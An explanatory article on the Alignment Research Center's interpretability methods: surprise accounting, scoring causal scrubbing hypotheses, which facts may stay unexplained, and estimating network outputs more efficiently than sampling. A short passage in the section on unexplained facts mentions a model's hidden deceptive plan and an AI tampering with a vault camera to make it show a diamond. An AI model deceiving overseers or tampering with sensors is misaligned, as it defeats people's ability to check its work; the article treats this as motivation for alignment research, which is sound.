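With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs is like a coin toss. An OR gate gives TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs, so if we know the final gate is an OR, each TRUE has a probability of 75% and a surprise of 0.415 bits. Specifying that the gate is an OR takes one bit, because it could have been an AND.

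At the first layer, a connection has a NOT gate in one half exactly when the matching connection in the other half lacks one. At every later layer, matching connections either both have a NOT gate or both lack one. This pattern makes the two halves tend to disagree, which raises the probability of TRUE to 78.125%. The pattern covers 15 pairs of connections and requires 15 bits, but it saves only 15.08 bits.

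Wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. Together with the NOT gates, this makes the bottom half output the opposite of the top half. One half is always TRUE, so the final OR gate always outputs TRUE. These last seven bits remove all the remaining surprise.

A researcher who added details one at a time and kept only those that clearly helped might have discarded the pattern of NOT gates, even though the last step doesn't work without it. The same could happen to someone refining a causal scrubbing hypothesis while watching its score.

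Surprise accounting also gives researchers a reason to stop looking for a better explanation. ARC built the bottom half by copying and negating a random top half, so there was no further structure to find. In general, if the total surprise of an explanation is no greater than the amount of selection that went into producing the behaviour, researchers have no reason to expect a better one. By the same reasoning, a lookup table is an acceptable explanation of memorised facts if no other explanation has a lower total surprise.

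### Pricing a scrubbing claim

Redwood Research had not settled on a way to reward specific hypotheses. A tentative proposal from outside ARC applies surprise accounting to this problem by penalizing a hypothesis for the swaps it rules out.

The starting point is a network in which every path from input to output takes its input from a different, randomly chosen member of the dataset. With T paths and |D| inputs, there are |D|ᵀ equally likely combinations. A hypothesis narrows these down, and its price is

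log₂(all combinations / permitted combinations).

If the dataset has 1,024 inputs, the free choice of one input is worth 10 bits. For a network with four paths, the prices are:

| Claim | Inputs still chosen freely | Price in bits |
|---|---|---|
| All four paths matter | 0 | 40 |
| One path matters; the others share a random input | 1 | 30 |
| No path matters; all four share a random input | 1 | 30 |
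| One path matters; the others have separate random inputs | 3 | 10 |
| No path matters; all four have separate random inputs | 4 | 0 |

The claim that everything matters gets a perfect score on any network, but it now incurs the largest penalty. Sharing a random input also adds a penalty, which is sensible because sharing can preserve relations that the hypothesis doesn't explain.

The same formula can score claims about features, with fewer bits being better. In the network that compares two copies of h(x), the claim that both values must come from the same input scores about 10 bits, while the claim that only h must match scores 1 bit. The claim that identifies h therefore scores better.

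However, this measure doesn't always give the deeper claim a better score. In the three-bit model, the claim that input bits one and two matter allows two of the eight replacement inputs and scores 2 bits. The claim that the output carries whether those input bits differ allows four and gets a better score of 1 bit, although it doesn't explain how the network computes its answer. The score also ignores how complicated a feature is. A rule that takes a thousand pages to write down scores 1 bit if it divides the dataset in half.

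A claim could instead be penalized for its written length or for the computation needed to turn it into an estimate. The proposal's author tried and failed to find a formal connection between length and forbidden swaps, and came to doubt that forbidden swaps are a reasonable measure of surprise.

The other half of the account, the surprise that remains, is also unsettled, because a language model has no obvious number of outputs to sum it over, whereas ARC's circuit has 256 possible inputs. Suppose one claim takes 10 bits and predicts every output, while another takes none but leaves 1 bit of surprise per output. The second claim has the lower total over 5 outputs and the higher total over 1,000.

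The number of combinations also grows exponentially with the number of paths, so for most networks it is infeasible to check them all to find the good claim that needs the least computation.

### Which facts may stay unexplained

Every explanation has to leave some facts unexplained. The former ARC researcher who gave the "Obama" example objected in 2025 that ARC had no principled way to accept that completion as a brute fact while rejecting "the model behaves nicely when we ask it to" as one.

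ARC planned at the time to use an automatic search that would explain the most important things first, within a limited amount of computation. The critic doubted that anyone could define "important" correctly. Suppose a model represents the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not the connection between them. An explanation that derived both from gravity would look like an improvement. But a search rewarded for such discoveries might use all its computation on physics that the model doesn't represent, and never reach the model's deceptive plan.

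The obvious fix is to explain only as much as the model itself has learned, but the critic found it hard to say what this would mean for the networks ARC was studying, such as a small one that finds the second-largest number in a list.

Explanations that refer to goals cause more trouble. We can reasonably expect a shop's shelves to be full because competent staff have the job of stacking them. But if a camera shows a diamond in its vault, it would be dangerous to accept the explanation that a competent AI has the job of making the camera show it, because that would be equally true if the AI had tampered with the camera.

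An ARC researcher replied that a formal theory of heuristic arguments would probably be useful even if the larger plan changed, provided the theory applied convincingly to neural networks. After more discussion, the researcher conceded that no realistic application to alignment could avoid the question of brute facts, since any model worth worrying about will have learned from real-world data. The researcher still thought it made sense to work mainly on explaining computation first, because the question about data should become more concrete once such explanations exist.

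Generating the inputs with a second network would still depend indirectly on real-world data, because that network would have learned from it. The whole problem would become computation, but somebody would also have to explain the second network.

ARC had previously been willing to treat some logical facts, such as a chess queen being worth nine pawns, as brute facts, meaning regularities that need no explanation. In 2026 a researcher who had returned to ARC proposed allowing brute facts only about data from an unknown source, so that nothing in a purely computational system would count as one. Under this rule, an explanation of a chess-playing network should predict how much less likely the network is to beat a given opponent after losing its queen, and do so more accurately than playing out a set of games would.

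For real-world data, the rule prefers simple facts. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" takes up a tiny part of a language model's parameters. But the claim that the model always behaves nicely is about as complicated as the model itself, because it depends on the model's internal machinery as well as the data. An explanation should therefore start with many small facts about the data and derive the nice behaviour from them.

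This answers the worry about logical facts more convincingly than the worry about data. ARC can no longer treat a failure to explain how a network plays chess as a regularity, so it could find out that it is wrong. But the researcher acknowledged that the worry about data had received less attention, and that deciding which facts about the data to model still involves choosing which ones deserve the effort. ARC has yet to test whether the simple facts can be separated from the model's own machinery in a large language model.

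### Where causal scrubbing crosses that line

Causal scrubbing samples both inputs from a dataset and the activations the model computes on them. The 2026 rule allows sampling the inputs if nobody knows what process produced them. The distribution of the activations follows from the inputs and the weights, so by the same rule an explanation ought to derive it.

The rule separates two possible reasons for the fixed size of a in the s × a² model, which can't be distinguished by resampling. If an earlier layer rescales a, that is a fact about the weights, so an explanation should include it. If no input in the data increases a further, the explanation could take that fact about the data as given, but it should still show how a depends on the input.

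Similarly, in the one-neuron model, the error of 2x₁x₂ follows from the weights, but how often x₁ and x₂ occur together depends on the data.

The researchers have even less reason to accept unexplained facts about the bracket checker, because they generated its random sequences themselves. A full explanation would calculate the network's accuracy from the weights and the rules for generating the sequences.

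A scrubbing test could move in this direction by drawing its replacement activations from a distribution the researcher calculated from the weights, instead of copying them from other runs. If the calculation missed something the network relies on, such as the fixed size of a, performance would fall. The test would still run the network, but only to check the predicted distribution.

### Competing with random sampling

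ARC now judges explanations by whether they help to estimate a network's average output. The baseline is sampling, which runs the network on N random inputs and takes the mean. Its expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) conjectures that a method based on the network's structure can always do at least as well with the same amount of computation, if it has a suitable explanation of the network. The explanation may be about as long as the network's list of parameters. ARC calls this conjecture the matching sampling principle.

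The method has to be mechanistic, a term ARC does not formally define. Suppose everything known about a network suggests an average output of 0, but the output is 1 on each of a hundred sampled inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimate would be 100/2ⁿ, where 2ⁿ is the number of possible inputs, unless someone found a reason why the other inputs should resemble those hundred.

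An explanation that only gave the average could satisfy a loosely stated version of the principle, so ARC requires the same explanation to help answer a range of randomly chosen questions about the network.

Knowing the structure helps most with rare events. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows this can estimate each probability separately, with about 3 million samples in total, and multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸, whereas observing a catastrophe directly would take around 10¹⁸ samples.

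ARC's explanations need not be readable, because an algorithm will use them. ARC expects them to be as large as the network and possibly as incomprehensible to a human. A causal scrubbing hypothesis, by contrast, usually names features a person can understand. A researcher who wants insight into a network may find an ARC explanation useless even if its estimates are excellent.

### Results for random networks

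ARC's first results concerned problems with random components. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes methods that compete with sampling on several of these problems, including estimating the probability that a random point satisfies all of the conditions in a list of random linear conditions.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, then beat sampling for a type of neural network. The weights are random, the inputs follow a bell curve, and the task is to estimate the average output of one particular network from its weights. The method works forward through the layers:

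1. Begin with the known distribution of the inputs.
2. At each matrix of weights, calculate how the matrix changes the means of the activations, their variances and the correlations between them.
3. At each ReLU, use a series expansion to approximate what happens to the same quantities.
4. At the output, report the mean.

To improve accuracy, the method also tracks higher-order cumulants, which describe how a distribution differs from a bell curve. If it tracks cumulants up to order K, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ for large n, where n is the number of neurons per layer. With K = 3, doubling n divides the squared error by eight.

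Two different neurons in a wide random network are only weakly correlated, so a rough approximation of their relationship does little harm. But a neuron is perfectly correlated with itself, and using the same approximation in that case causes an error that doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. When Wu and colleagues removed the corrections for this error, the method no longer matched sampling in wide networks.

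With 256 neurons per layer and the same number of arithmetic operations, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 for four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. According to the theory, they would outperform sampling again in a wide enough network.

The advantage was greater for rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last layer so that the output was 1 only when a value exceeded 3, then estimated how often this happened. The method used about as much computation as running 5,695 samples. Sampling on that budget is worse than guessing a probability of zero for any event rarer than about 1 in 5,700. The method had a relative error below 30% for events 100 times rarer, about 1 in 570,000.

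In practice the method often takes longer to run than sampling, because ARC has not optimised it for real hardware. Nobody knows whether a mechanistic method can match sampling as the number of layers grows, or when the layers are narrow and the estimate has to be very precise. ARC has launched a public contest to improve on its algorithms, with at least $100,000 in prizes.

### Trained networks are much harder

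ARC's method suits random networks because they have no learned structure, so its default assumption of no structure is close to true. ARC expects that training makes some higher-order relations among activations important, and that a method that drops them will make errors. It plans to supply the method with advice about which relations to track, and to update that advice at every step of training, but has not yet done so.

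ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks, illustrates the difficulty. Many of the networks take a list of numbers and output the position of the second-largest. The smallest of these takes two numbers, has 10 parameters and is wrong on about one input in 13,000.

ARC derived that error rate from the weights. The network divides the plane of possible inputs into regions and applies a different linear formula in each. In most regions, the signs and relative sizes of the weights ensure the right answer. In two regions, the formula compares the inputs using weights that are equal to within about one part in 2,000, and the mistakes come from the thin slice of inputs where this small difference makes the answer wrong. The explanation has a total surprise of about 40 bits, 22 of which are for the two nearly equal pairs of weights. Estimating the error rate this accurately by sampling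 would take tens of thousands of runs.

| Numbers in the list | Parameters | Accuracy | ARC's estimate compared with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 99.99% | much more efficient |
| 3 | 32 | 98.5% | roughly equal |
| 10 | 432 | 95.3% | no competitive estimate |

The 432-parameter network is partly understood. One of its neurons approximately stores the largest number so far, excluding the latest, and others compare the latest number with the largest of a selected group. ARC extended this idea into a hand-designed network that gets 99% of lists right. But most of the original network's neurons have no known counterpart in that design, and the small errors in the descriptions of the others add up. ARC says it would consider matching sampling on this network a major breakthrough. It already knows enough about those few neurons to write and test a causal scrubbing hypothesis, but not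 enough to derive the 95.3%.
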